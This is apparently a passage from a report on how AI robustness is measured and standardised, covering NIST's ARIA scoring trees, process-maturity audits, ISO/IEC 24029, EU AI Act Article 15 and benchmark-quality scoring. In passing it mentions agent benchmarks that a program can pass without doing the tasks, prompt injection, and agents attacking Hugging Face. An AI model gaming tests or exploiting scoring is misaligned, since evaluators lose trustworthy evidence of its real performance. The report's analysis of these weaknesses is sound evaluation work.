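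Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain how NIST combines these answers into its Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. Contextual robustness here means that a system keeps up its performance across a variety of real situations and user expectations. The index has the form of a tree, with the individual answers at the bottom:

1. Convert every answer to a risk between 0 and 10, where higher is worse.
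2. Combine all the answers to the same question.
3. Combine the questions into one score for the annotators and one for the testers, separately for each level of testing.
4. Average those two scores. Model testing has only the annotators' score.
5. Take the highest of the three results as the overall score.

For the travel planner, the annotators' score in red teaming was 3.52 and the red teamers' own score was 2.24, which gives an average of 2.88. That was higher than the results for model testing and field testing, so it became the overall score. These are the results for the three applications whose trees NIST (2025) published:

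| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (the highest) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns readers not to compare the columns, because each one describes a different application on a different task. Comparing the rows for a single application is more useful. The meal planner, for example, did badly on the script but fairly well with people. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that the annotators noticed, that the application may handle isolated automated prompts badly, or that the script may not resemble real use. Each explanation would require a different fix, and a reader who saw only the 6.30 wouldn't know that the results differed.

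The overall score also depends on using the highest of the three levels' results. The meal planner scores 6.30 this way, but it would score 4.16 with the average and 3.39 with the median. Using the highest result makes sense if a weakness at any level is a concern, but it also gives full weight to a noisy result. Greenberg and colleagues note that the meal planner's high scores came from small samples. The script for its task contained only eight prompts.

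Field testers and annotators can disagree because they know different things. The testers' answers about whether the TV guide had revealed spoilers scored 0.0, the best possible result, while the annotators' score for broken rules in field testing was 3.26. Part of the annotators' score may reflect information that the guide wrongly withheld, but someone who hasn't seen a series may also fail to recognise a spoiler.

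Annotators aren't perfect judges either. When they reached the question of whether an application had broken a rule, they couldn't decide in 111 of 741 initial answers. Their scores for superfluous information in field testing also look suspiciously alike. The three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42, even though they ran on different models and did different jobs. Greenberg and colleagues list superfluous content among the recurring risks. The applications may really have been equally wordy, but the scores could also reflect the annotators' habits or the conversion to the 10-point scale.

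Greenberg and colleagues define a strict rule for comparing two trees that have the same structure. If $F_k(\mathcal{M})$ is the risk at node $k$ of tree $\mathcal{M}$, then

$$\mathcal{M}_1 \preceq \mathcal{M}_2 \iff F_k(\mathcal{M}_1) \le F_k(\mathcal{M}_2) \ \text{ for every node } k$$

One application ranks above another only if it does at least as well at every point in the tree. This rule avoids arguments about weights but leaves many pairs unranked. For instance, the travel planner has a lower overall risk than the TV guide, but field testers rated its accuracy worse (3.33 against 1.67), so neither would rank above the other even if both had done the same task.

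For now, NIST doesn't rank applications, because the scores come without any measure of uncertainty. The pilot had 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, and it scored only risks to validity and reliability. According to NIST's *ARIA Program Overview*, the programme isn't designed for oversight, reporting or certification. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual that sets out the elements of an ARIA-style evaluation. An organisation that runs one will have to recruit its own testers and annotators, and the cost of this is probably the main obstacle to using the method widely.

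### Judging the developer's process

Some security specialists doubt that any test of the finished system is adequate. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) argues that benchmarks fail even to measure what AI can do, and that security is harder still to measure because it emerges from the whole system. A model that does well on security tasks, such as finding flaws in code, isn't necessarily secure. The institute also cites UC Berkeley research in which a program could get nearly perfect scores on eight prominent agent benchmarks without completing a single task.

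That research shows that people can cheat on these benchmarks, but not that the published scores came from cheating. The institute's conclusion that benchmarks don't work is therefore too strong, and RobustBench's standard test did expose weak defences.

The institute bases its proposal on the history of software security. In 1998, specialists mostly worried about one type of programming error, the buffer overflow, and tested finished programs by trying to break in. Over the next decades they began to analyse the source code, then the design, and finally how companies develop software. The institute believes that AI security in 2026 is about where software security was in 1998, with prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text that a model reads) in place of buffer overflows and red teaming in place of break-in tests.

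The best-known result of that history is the Building Security In Maturity Model, or BSIMM. Assessors go through a list of more than a hundred activities, such as training programmers or reviewing a design for weaknesses, and record which ones a company carries out. The company can compare its results with those of others in its industry and with its own from earlier years. Assessors using a version for AI might check whether the developer knows where its training data came from, whether someone outside the development team attacks each new model, and whether anyone follows up on the findings.

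The approach has influential supporters. *On AI Security* (Schneier, 2026) calls the institute's paper a "good report". Gary McGraw helped to create BSIMM, and CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, introduces him as a co-founder of the institute. The paper's favourable description of BSIMM is therefore unsurprising.

A good process doesn't prove that the product is good. Two companies can both report that they review every design, even if one spends a week on each review and the other ten minutes. Even a careful company can miss something. OpenAI had validated the environment from which its agents attacked Hugging Face, so an earlier process assessment could have given it credit for the step that failed. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) similarly argues that an organisation can show that it completed every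 step of an evaluation and still not understand the results.

Evidence that companies with more mature processes release safer systems could answer this objection, but it is hard to collect because a company that looks harder for flaws also finds and reports more of them. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack ($R^2 = 0.097$), and it concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort that companies invest in developing, testing and deploying them. This offers some indirect support, though spending money and hours on safeguards isn't the same as completing a list of activities.

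The Berryville Institute expects a movement toward process assessment, like the one in software security, to help, but it says that we still won't get a security meter for AI.

### How the approaches compare

The table compares these approaches with an ordinary benchmark score. The entries are judgements based on the cases above, and a particular evaluation could differ from them depending on how well it is run.

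| Approach | Cost | Can someone repeat it? | Can we compare systems? | How could a developer game it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort to break safeguards | Hours to weeks of scarce expert time | Poorly, because attackers learn | Only with similar attackers, requests and access | Defend mainly the requests that the experts try |
| Audited claim | Depends on the claim and the access | Yes, if the developer keeps the version and the data | Only if the claims are the same | Choose claims that are easy to meet |
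| ARIA-style evaluation | High, with people at most stages | Partly, with new testers | Not yet | Prepare for prompts and tasks that are already public |
| Process maturity | Moderate, mostly interviews and documents | Fairly well | Companies, but not their systems | Carry out the activities superficially |
| Benchmark score | Low | Yes | Yes, on that test | Train on the questions or exploit the scoring |

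The benchmark's results are easy to compare because every system faces the same fixed questions, but developers can prepare for those questions. Expert attackers are harder to prepare for because they change their approach when something doesn't work. This also makes their results harder to compare, since no two systems face quite the same test.

Greenberg and colleagues hope that measurement trees will be harder to game, partly because readers can see how each score was produced. But openness can also make gaming easier. NIST published all of the pilot's scripted prompts, which lets outsiders judge their quality but also lets developers train on them. The questionnaires are probably harder to game, because it is difficult to make a person satisfied with a bad travel plan.

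The approaches also answer different questions, so the bank with the chatbot may want several. It can use effort figures to judge whether the safeguards would stop a casual attacker. It can ask for an audited claim about the risk it worries about most, for example that the chatbot never reveals another customer's balance. A field test with a few dozen customers may reveal problems that no claim covers. The bank will also depend on updates it can't test in advance, and for those the supplier's process is about the only evidence available.

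### Why keep simple scores?

None of these alternatives is fast enough for daily work. A developer may change a model, a prompt or a filter several times a week and needs to know at once whether something got worse. Suppose the developer runs the same 1,000 prompts every night, and the system fails on 20 of them (2%) on Monday and 60 (6%) on Tuesday, after an update. If the runs are otherwise alike, that increase is far too large to blame on chance, so the update probably broke something.

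For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the 1,000 prompts represent real use, because the developer is claiming only that the system got worse between versions (a regression), not that its true failure rate is 6%. A small, unrepresentative test can detect regressions well if it is sensitive to the kinds of fault that updates cause. It can't show that an update did no harm, because the harm may be in something it doesn't test.

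Simple scores also let people compete. NIST gives this as a reason for its other evaluations, which use common tasks, data and metrics to lower the cost of research, show the state of the art and identify promising directions. A small university group that could never afford 51 red teamers can download a benchmark and show in an afternoon that its method beats a large company's.

Competition gives developers a reason to train for the test, which makes its score less informative over time. Organisers can delay this by keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly. Each replacement makes new results harder to compare with old ones, unless the organisers also run some older systems on the new questions.

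## How far has standardised measurement got?

Existing standards and drafts for AI robustness cover much of the terminology, test procedure and reporting, but they supply little test data and mostly leave the thresholds to companies. A standard could fix all five, as the technical standard and law behind a refrigerator's energy rating do. That rating is useful because they define energy consumption and specify how laboratories test it, what manufacturers must report, the conditions every refrigerator is tested under, and how little energy it must use to earn each letter.

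### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The main series of standards is ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks. It comes from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Companies follow such standards voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them to.

Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is a technical report that gives background and sets no requirements. It contains the definition that no model can meet, which is maintaining performance "under any circumstances". Its workflow is more practical:

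1. State the robustness goals and choose the metrics.
2. Plan the tests and write the plan down in a protocol.
3. Run the tests.
4. Analyse the results with the metrics from step 1.
5. Interpret the analysis.
6. Decide whether the system has met the goals. If it hasn't, go back to whichever earlier step needs fixing.

Going back in the last step can include changing the metrics. That makes sense if the first test was faulty, but a company could also keep changing its metrics until its system passes.

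Part 1 sorts the methods for assessing robustness into three kinds. Statistical methods measure performance on specified data, formal methods prove properties of the network, and empirical methods, such as field trials, rely on observation and expert judgement. Each provides only what Part 1 calls "partial indicators" of robustness, which an evaluator has to consider together.

Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which can produce a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. It lists four properties to check, illustrated here with a self-driving car. Stability means that the output stays the same, as when noise doesn't change the car's reading of a road sign. Sensitivity is how far the output moves, such as whether a little glare turns the steering wheel by more than two degrees. Relevance is about which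 parts of the input influence the output, since a sign reader that relies on the colour of the sky is unlikely to work everywhere. Reachability is whether a series of decisions can lead to a particular state, such as the car leaving its lane.

### The draft on statistical methods

Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* is still a draft, dated 8 December 2025. It sets requirements for companies that assess robustness statistically. They must document the system's intended domain of use, the unusual conditions they want to test, and a threshold for passing. If the method needs it, they must also specify how the output may change.

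These items are close to the four details that Freiesleben and Grote use to specify what "robust" means. The draft keeps the impossible definition from Part 1, but a company that follows the draft can conclude only that its system is robust in one particular respect.

The draft separates robustness within the intended domain from robustness outside it. For a system that transcribes German as spoken in Germany, background noise and a cheap microphone are part of the domain, while Austrian German is outside it. A change in the mix of users counts as well. Suppose the system correctly transcribes 90% of men's sentences and 96% of women's. With equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy is 93%. If 80% of the speakers are men, overall accuracy falls to 91.2%, although accuracy for each group is unchanged.

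The committee describes five families of measure:

| Family | What the evaluator measures | How to judge the result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | The difference in accuracy, or another metric, between normal and unusual data | Against a threshold |
| Response to a chosen perturbation | The share of tests that the system fails, such as keeping its answer when two letters change places | Against a threshold |
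| Separability | An estimated lower limit on the smallest change that alters the decision | Only by comparison with other models |
| Statistical reliability engineering | The probability that the system violates a robustness property | Against a threshold |
| Curvature | How simple the shape of the network's outputs is | Only by comparison with other models |

The second family often needs no correct answers, because the evaluator only compares two outputs. It can also cover cases where the output should change. The draft suggests testing a program that judges the mood of a text by adding a cheerful phrase at the end and checking that the program doesn't become much less confident that the text is positive. Such a test could catch a program that ignores too much, like the digit classifiers that kept their answer after the digit changed.

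The fourth family includes multi-level splitting, which Webb and colleagues used to find very rare failures. The fifth assumes that real data occupy a much simpler region than the full set of possible inputs. The argument is that if the outputs also form a simple shape, without sharp bends, a change in the input has less effect.

### Who sets the threshold?

For the three families with thresholds, the company must choose the threshold before the assessment, so that it can't see a drop of six points and then decide that seven would have been acceptable. The draft does not specify a value for the threshold. The company bases its choice on the task, the domain, the use case, existing knowledge and good practice, and must justify it in writing.

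Suppose two companies test how well their systems transcribe speech with people talking in the background. The first allows accuracy to drop by four percentage points and measures a drop of 3.5. The second allows ten points and measures eight. Under the draft standard, both can call their systems robust to background speech, even though the second loses more than twice as much accuracy as the first. The second company may have a good reason for its higher limit, for instance if its customers only search old recordings for keywords, but a buyer would have to read both companies' documents to find out.

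A system could also pass by chance under the draft, which compares the measured drop with the threshold and doesn't mention sampling error at that point. Part 1 does call for an appropriate statistical test. The road-sign classifier that failed its audit because of its margin of error would pass if only the measured figure counted.

The committee warns that separability and curvature scores should be used to compare models, not to assess a single model in absolute terms. Its example of a separability method estimates a local Lipschitz constant with extreme value theory, as CLEVER did. The warning is sensible, but such scores may be unreliable even for comparing models, because CLEVER's ranking of networks differed from the one produced by a strong attack.

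Two other passages in the draft need caution. It lists low entropy, meaning that a model gives nearly all its confidence to one answer, as a sign of robustness, but a model can be confidently wrong, as with the altered photographs of moles. For attacks, it suggests measuring how many inputs the model misclassifies when the attacker may change them by a fixed amount. It names two gradient-following attacks as possible tools but does not require an adaptive attack. A company whose model has masked gradients could therefore follow this advice and report a result that is far too good.

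### Testing over a system's lifetime

Other parts of the draft would improve on common practice. Companies would have to test meaningful combinations of perturbations as well as each one separately, since combinations can be much harder to withstand. They should also keep the content of the test data independent of the training data as far as is practical.

After release, companies have to collect new data regularly and check that the system still meets its thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. If a system keeps learning while in use, they have to test it on both its old and its new data, because it might get better at the new cases while getting worse at the old ones. They should also check the effects of moving the network to different hardware, which may round numbers differently.

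The draft includes rules for choosing the data but no datasets. Testers can use pairs, such as the same sentence with and without background noise, or two separate sets, such as recordings from Berlin and Vienna. Pairs make the effect of the noise easier to isolate because nothing else differs. With separate sets, the Viennese speakers might also be older or have worse microphones, and the drop in accuracy would then not be due to dialect alone. The draft therefore requires the condition under test to be the main difference between the two sets.

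The committee also counts some organisational measures as robustness. If a system hands control to an operator when it meets an unfamiliar input, the evaluator can assess how reliably it detects such inputs. Car B's handover in the fog is robustness by the committee's definition but resilience by this report's, so even a shared standard won't stop people from using the two words differently.

The committee has not finished Part 3. The draft reached the "close of voting" stage on 28 April 2026, and ISO/IEC still listed it as under development in June. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that tracks standards work, also listed it as a draft in September, in *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 AI — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. The text may still change as a result of the vote.

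### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Developers of systems that keep learning after release must limit biased outputs from feedback loops. A feedback loop can arise when a system sends police to certain streets and then learns from the arrests they make there.

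Tamponi and colleagues point out that the Act acknowledges that benchmarks and measurement methods are still lacking, and has the European Commission work with others to develop them. Harmonised European standards are supposed to supply the details. Once the EU has cited such a standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. A company may use another method, but then has to show that the method meets the law.

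Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, accepted the Commission's request for such standards in May 2023, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. According to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, the Commission had listed accuracy and robustness as separate items. The committee at first planned to cover both in one document. DIN, the German standards body, dates the start of that work to May 2025 on its project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*. ISS, the Serbian standards body, closed comments on the combined draft on 6 January 2026.

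The committee then seems to have divided the series differently. Part 2 is now about transparency, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, although DIN still shows the old title above a description of the new contents. In August 2026 DIN registered a project for a new Part 4 on accuracy alone. There seems to be no separate part on robustness so far. The committee may be planning one or may cover the subject elsewhere, but companies can't yet use a harmonised standard on robustness to show that they comply with Article 15.

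Other European standards have moved faster. The European committee had published 18 documents by July 2026 and was working on 35 more, according to an official data sheet from Luxembourg, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The published documents include a quality management standard for companies that have to follow the Act. It is probably easier to agree on how a company should organise its work than on what its system has to achieve. A draft on cybersecurity, which could cover some of the attacks that robustness testers study, went out for comment on 7 May, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence*.

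In July 2026, the EU also amended the Act to give companies more time, postponing many of the duties for high-risk systems a few days before they would have begun. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The delay gives the committees time to finish their standards, but it doesn't settle how detailed those standards should be.

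### One standard or many?

The Commission's Joint Research Centre wants a few standards that apply to all sectors, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary. It also expects the cross-sector standards to be clear and prescriptive enough to guide companies in choosing tests.

General standards have several advantages over sector-specific ones. A few documents are easier to write and keep up to date than dozens, and the committees are already late with the few they have. A company that sells the same language model to banks, schools and hospitals would rather follow one set of rules than three. General rules also make it easier for an auditor to move between sectors.

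Tamponi and colleagues doubt that a standard can be both general enough for every system and specific enough for a company to know which tests to run. They note that, in its request, the Commission allows for specifications for particular domains and asks for at least a range of technical options. They also object that the planned robustness standards are mostly about neural networks, which leaves out other kinds of AI.

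One proposal is to divide standards into several layers. General standards would set the principles and shared vocabulary. Standards for each domain would list the perturbations that matter there, explain where they come from, and suggest ways to reduce their effects. For a system that reads chest X-rays, the standard might list new scanner models, unusual patient groups and poor positioning, and require images from at least two outside hospitals.

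The third layer would be a living repository of recommended methods, run by the European standards organisations. Companies could propose new tests and report how existing ones worked. It would also recommend benchmarks for particular tasks and help companies use regulatory sandboxes, where they test systems under an authority's supervision. Tamponi and colleagues hope this would keep guidance up to date between revisions of the standards.

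The Part 3 draft supports their diagnosis, because a careful company can follow it and still have little idea which threshold to choose. But companies have an interest in proposing tests for the repository that their own products pass, so the same experts who are already behind with the standards would have to check the proposals. New methods would also have only informative status at first, so a company that used one would gain advice but no presumption of compliance.

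A cheaper first step would be to make the existing standards easier to access. ISO charges 67 Swiss francs for the 16-page draft of Part 3. Tamponi and colleagues think restricted access is one reason researchers keep using other definitions of robustness.

### American guidance

In the United States, NIST has recently concentrated on how evaluators run tests and the terms they use for attacks. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) describes NIST AI 800-2, a draft released at the end of January 2026. The draft covers how to choose a language-model benchmark, run it and report the results. NIST accepted comments until 31 March.

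Under the draft, evaluators should first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result. They should then document whether the benchmark measures it directly or is only a proxy. A bank that tests its customer-service chatbot with exam questions about finance is using a proxy, because the chatbot could pass the exam and still handle an angry customer badly. NIST considers automated benchmarks most suitable for tasks that are structured, easy to verify and stable over time. These benchmarks work less well for tasks that are subjective or involve people.

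The draft also warns that a model that can search the web may find the answers to the test, as agents did in Princeton's tests. Evaluators should report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what they tested. NIST AI 800-3, the later report on statistical models, explains some of the mathematics behind such intervals.

In July 2026 NIST announced AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If NIST keeps the data from developers, they can't train their models on it. But outsiders would then have to trust NIST's results, because they couldn't check the questions for mistakes or repeat the test.

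On 9 November NIST published a draft taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), with comments due by 18 December. Apostol Vassilev, whose proof about guardrails NIST announced in June, is a co-author. The draft builds on NIST's earlier taxonomies but focuses on agents and adds an index of attacks against them (NIST, 2026).

Shared names for attacks could prevent some bad comparisons. If two laboratories report success rates for "prompt injection", one may mean instructions that the user types and the other may mean instructions hidden on a web page that the agent reads. Separate index entries for these attacks would make the difference clear. But even when both laboratories use the same name for the same attack, their success rates are hard to compare if one tried it once and the other tried it a hundred times.

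NIST wants the taxonomy to inform later standards, but its vocabulary is still changing. Earlier editions referred to AI, while the new draft refers to "SI systems", where SI stands for super intelligence.

### How good are the benchmarks?

A standard could require companies to use a particular benchmark, but only if the benchmark is good enough. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how well language-model benchmarks support the conclusions that people draw from them. A team of 29 experts read 445 papers that introduced a benchmark, selected from 46,114 papers from leading conferences. The benchmarks cover many subjects, not just robustness.

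About 78% of the papers defined what they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas, such as harmlessness. 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the other benchmarks, more than 370 of them, can't easily tell whether a difference between two models is real or due to chance.

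A convenient choice of questions can distort a benchmark's results. A benchmark that reuses problems from a mathematics exam that bans calculators contains numbers that are easy to work with, because the examiners chose them for people calculating by hand. A model's score on these problems doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers, on which language models do worse.

GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, does better on many points. Its developers wrote new questions for it and reported results over several runs. But models score much lower on similar questions written later, which suggests that the original questions had leaked into their training data. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics and recommend adding reworded questions. They are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning in general.

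The review excludes benchmarks that companies release without going through a conference, and the experts didn't always agree. When two of them read the same paper, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than they look, but statistical testing was so rare that it would probably still be rare on a second reading.

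A newer audit, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), examines 56 benchmarks using the idea from psychology that tests of the same quality should give similar results and tests of different qualities shouldn't. By that standard, the weak correlations between robustness tests give reason to doubt that they all measure the same quality.

### A score for benchmarks

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, went a step further and scored the benchmarks themselves. Their system, BenchRisk, covers 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead someone who has to make a decision, and 196 measures that reduce these risks. Every failure $f$ has a severity $s_f$ between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1. Each measure $m$ that the benchmark's developers have taken reduces the likelihood by a share $l_m$, the severity by a share $v_m$,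 or both. The benchmark earns points for the reduction in risk:

$$\text{points}_f = s_f - s_f \prod_m (1-l_m)(1-v_m)$$

For example, developers may be able to run a benchmark as often as they like and adjust their model until it scores well. This failure has a severity of 0.8. If the organisers restrict the number of runs, the likelihood falls by 70%, so the risk drops from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points. McGregor and colleagues add up the points for five dimensions and convert each total to a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows five of the 26 benchmarks they scored.

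| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Coverage | Consistency | Clarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate (safety) | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI, private version (puzzles) | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 61 |
| ARC-AGI, public version | 9 | 69 | 44 | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 | 49 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 5 | 41 | 17 | 60 | 34 | 31 |

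Most benchmarks score lowest on longevity, which is how long their results stay useful. Developers can train on published questions, so the public version of ARC-AGI scores 9 for longevity and the private version 52, although the two score about the same on everything else. Secrecy doesn't protect a benchmark for ever, since models have now mastered the original ARC-AGI puzzles.

AILuminate has the best BenchRisk score, partly because MLCommons keeps the benchmark's judge secret. A developer with a copy of the judge could block every response it would flag and get a perfect result. The score covers the ordinary safety test, not the later jailbreak benchmark, whose judge made many mistakes. One of the BenchRisk researchers also worked on AILuminate, so readers may want an independent check, although two other benchmarks that a BenchRisk researcher helped develop ranked only seventh and twelfth.

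The scores depend on expert estimates, such as the 0.8 and the 70% in the example. Deciding which measures a benchmark has taken also requires judgement. Five people who scored BBQ separately agreed on 117 of the 196 measures. In future, benchmark developers will be able to score themselves without supplying evidence. They know their own work best but also have the most to gain from a high score.

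McGregor and colleagues compared some of their BenchRisk results with those of BetterBench, an earlier system for rating benchmarks, and found no significant relationship. BetterBench scores benchmarks on what researchers need, including open data, while BenchRisk is for people deciding whether to use a model. As with robustness, two careful scores for benchmark quality can differ when they serve different purposes.

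### What can committees standardise now?

The table shows what the main documents would settle and what they leave to someone else.

| Document | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-1 (2021) | Basic terms and a six-step workflow | Goals, metrics and pass marks |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) | How to select and manage formal methods | What a particular system has to prove |
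| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (draft) | Test procedure, documentation, and the duty to set a threshold first | The test data and the threshold |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | A legal duty to be appropriately robust | How to measure it and how much is enough |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Good practice for running and reporting benchmarks | Which benchmark suits a given use |
| NIST SP 2400-102 (draft) | Names for attacks and defences | How to measure their success |

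Reporting is the easiest part of measurement to standardise. A committee could require every robustness result to come with the version of the system, the perturbations or attacks, the number of tries, the source of the test data, the threshold and the date the company chose it, and a margin of error. If a language model judged the outputs, the report should include its error rates. None of this requires agreement on what robustness is, and most of it takes little extra work because the testers already have the information. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the Oxford-led review used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates, so requiring a margin of error would by itself change common practice.

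Committees could also standardise much of the procedure soon. Companies in any sector can set thresholds in advance, keep test data separate from training data and retest after an update. The hardest part to standardise is testing with attackers, because an adaptive attack has to fit the particular defence. A standard can require a competent person to try such an attack, but it can't describe the attack beforehand.

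Shared test data is possible for narrow tasks such as reading road signs, as long as someone pays to renew it. For language models, a published set of jailbreaks stops being a useful test once developers have trained their models to resist it, and a secret set requires an organisation that everyone trusts to hold it.

Pass marks that apply across domains are not realistic yet. Hardly anyone will notice if noise makes a program that sorts holiday photographs two percentage points less accurate. But if noise reduces the share of infected patients that an X-ray system finds by two points, two more of every hundred infected patients go home without treatment. Even for the same X-ray system, the right limit depends on whether a doctor also looks at the X-rays.

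A regulator could set a pass mark for one well-defined use if it knew how test results relate to harm. For self-driving cars, the death rate of human drivers is a reference point, although comparing a system with it takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. For most uses of AI, nobody has such evidence. Robustness to artificially damaged images was a poor guide to robustness on new photographs, so a strict minimum score on damaged images could force developers to improve the wrong thing.

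Standards for resilience are further behind, even though Article 15 mentions it. The five families in the Part 3 draft measure whether performance holds up, not how quickly it recovers. An ISO/IEC standard on data elements for reporting AI incidents, which Portail Qualité lists as under development, may help. If it requires companies to record when an incident began, when they noticed it and when they stopped it, regulators could at least compare detection and containment times across companies.
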